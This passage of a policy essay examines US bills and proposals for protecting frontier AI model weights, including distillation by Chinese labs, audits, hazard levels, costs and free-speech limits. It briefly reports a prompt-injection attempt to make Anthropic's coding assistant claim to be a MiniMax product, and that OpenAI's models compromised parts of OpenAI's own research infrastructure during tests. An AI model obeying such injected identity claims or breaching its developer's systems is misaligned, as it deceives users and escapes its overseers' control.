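Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. According to Mills, it would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could assess whether they would help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Despite the bill's title, this assessment would not by itself make the models harder to steal.

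An earlier bill from Gottheimer addresses the problem more directly. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from his congressional office, announced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the NSA to write a security "playbook" for AI. According to PYMNTS, the Senate version requires the playbook to cover weight protection, insider threats, network access control and counterespionage. The NSA would report to the congressional intelligence committees within 180 days and again a year later.

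An NSA playbook would only be advice, but the NSA knows more than most about how states break into computer systems. NIST's overlays could then turn that advice into controls that an assessor can check. The NSA would have to publish enough for companies to act on without revealing how it learned about the attacks, so the public version may lack detail.

A House draft bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also set up centres for testing AI security and renew the law that lets companies share information about threats without liability or antitrust risk. Congress extended that law in February 2026, but only until the end of September. The audit is the best of these ideas because it would provide outside evidence, and almost everything the public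 now knows about how companies guard their weights comes from the companies.

Broader proposals would give the government binding powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could also check who has access to the weights, if the law gave them that task.

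*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends something similar, with federal hazard levels for AI modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies would publish the levels within six months and set required safeguards for each. Examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The EU's code of practice lacks a rising minimum like this. Because the levels would be based on the danger of the model, rather than on the attacker as RAND's are, the agencies would still have to decide which attackers the safeguards at each level must withstand.

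OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Control is a sensible basis for dividing these duties, as EchoLeak showed. The document also admits that OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. A government that protects AI companies only against foreign spies would miss the threat from the companies' own models.

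### Distillation as a test case

Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, not a break-in. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax were doing this on a wide scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the accusation in more detail in a joint advisory on distillation, which names those three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's coding assistant that it was a MiniMax product.

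The agencies say that, to avoid being blocked, the companies send requests directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers that hide who the customer is. The companies also use a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a supplier blocks one route, software switches to another.

China's embassy called the White House's earlier charges "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The advisory gives many names but does not explain how the agencies obtained them. Part of it cannot be right as written, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and neither was on sale until August 2025 or later. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

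The agencies also call distillation the "core" of these companies' development. That is probably an exaggeration for the early stages of training, because billions of tokens are a tiny part of the trillions used to train a large model from scratch. It is more plausible for the later stages, where a much smaller number of good worked answers can teach a model to reason or write code. None of this refutes the main accusation, which matches what the American companies reported, but officials who want other countries to act on it should correct the errors.

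#### What the companies can do

A model company can limit the number of questions per account, verify who its customers are, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. Attackers get around per-account limits by using many accounts. If a rival wants a million answers and spreads the work over 2,000 accounts for 50 days, each account asks ten questions a day, fewer than many office workers ask. Only someone who can compare the accounts may notice that they are working through the same list of topics.

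The agencies recommend that model companies, cloud providers and resellers pool their observations. They also want companies to look for odd patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum.

Their third recommendation is riskier. They suggest that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. One warning sign they list is enterprise-scale use, which would fit the software firm behind the hospital's assistant because it sends questions from hundreds of clinicians through one account. If the model company wrongly suspected the firm, doctors could unknowingly receive slightly worse summaries of patients' records. The real distillers, according to the same advisory, test answer quality to detect such countermeasures. A company should block a suspicious account or ask its holder for identification, and never secretly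 degrade answers that someone may rely on.

#### What only the government can do

The distillers break the American companies' terms of use, but those companies would struggle to enforce a contract claim in China. The government can do more. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised to warn companies about foreign campaigns, let them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign entities accountable. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* lists these steps.

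The government's most important step may be to let AI companies coordinate against attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competitors, and their lawyers will worry about antitrust law if they exchange lists of customers. A clear legal exemption for sharing data about attacks would cost the government almost nothing. The exemption should not cover prices or commercial decisions about whom to serve.

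Penalties are less certain to work. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese AI companies. The agencies say distillation greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a leading model, so to deter an attacker, a penalty would have to cost more than distillation saves. The Office of Congressman Whitesides has backed a bill against distillation by foreign labs. Even a severe law would leave the proxies in place, since many are outside American jurisdiction. Government action could make distillation slower and more expensive, but a company that sells its model's answers cannot prevent people from training other models on them.

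### Who pays, and who gains control

Taxpayers could end up paying for state protection while shareholders keep the profits. Who should pay depends on what the government provides. The intelligence agencies already watch foreign hackers, so passing on a warning adds little cost. Companies should pay for guards, isolated networks and security staff, because these protect the companies' own property. If the government places examiners inside companies, it can charge the companies for them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the organisations it regulates.

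Secrecy is harder to justify than the agencies tend to assume. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published its framework for frontier models by October 2026, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and who could see it. A list of a company's weaknesses would help foreign spies, but they would gain little from knowing which companies have to meet a standard or how an official can punish those that don't. Congress and the public need that information to judge whether the protection works.

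An agency that protects a company also learns a lot about it, and may start to influence its research. Lotz mentions a report that AI-driven discoveries about encryption had alarmed the NSA, which feared that China might steal the work. The agency denied that it was slowing advances in technology. But it has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, and may want some discoveries kept secret. Congress could reduce this conflict by letting the NSA advise on defence while another agency decides whether a company may release a model, with a right of appeal to the courts.

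Model weights are not necessarily safer in government custody. Lohn's testimony mentions the theft of federal personnel records, and in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. If "full access" under the American AI Security Act meant giving the NSA a copy of the weights, there would be another copy that could be stolen. Testing the model on the developer's machines would avoid creating that copy.

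But leaving everything to the companies also has a drawback, because a company cannot ask for help against a spy it does not suspect. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, Eichensehr (2026) wants Congress to find out whether other important companies are at risk of espionage without realising it, as the chipmaker Nvidia is, and to push both the companies and the executive branch to improve their defences.

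#### Small companies

Security rules designed for the largest AI companies could shut out smaller ones. An established company can afford examiners, a large security team and an isolated network, but a start-up cannot. Duties should therefore depend on how dangerous the model would be if stolen. The software firm that adapts a model for hospitals would have to protect patient data and its own files, but would not need to withstand a foreign army's hackers.

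A dangerous model needs the same protection at a start-up as at a large company. The government could offer the start-up space in a secure data centre for a fee, or access to publicly funded testing. If neither was enough, the start-up would have to wait before training the model. Waiting would make it harder for start-ups to compete, but without this requirement the least protected company would determine how easily a foreign state could get such a model.

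#### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

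*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, shows what such protections might look like. The Court held that a censor had to decide quickly and go to court to defend a ban, and that the court had to rule promptly. If the same rules applied to model weights, the government could not leave a researcher who wanted to publish a model waiting indefinitely for a licence.

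The objection is much weaker against a duty to prevent theft, because a rule that two people must approve each copy of a secret model does not stop its developer from publishing anything. Congress should keep such security duties legally separate from any licence to publish or export weights, so that the duties survive if a court strikes down the licence.
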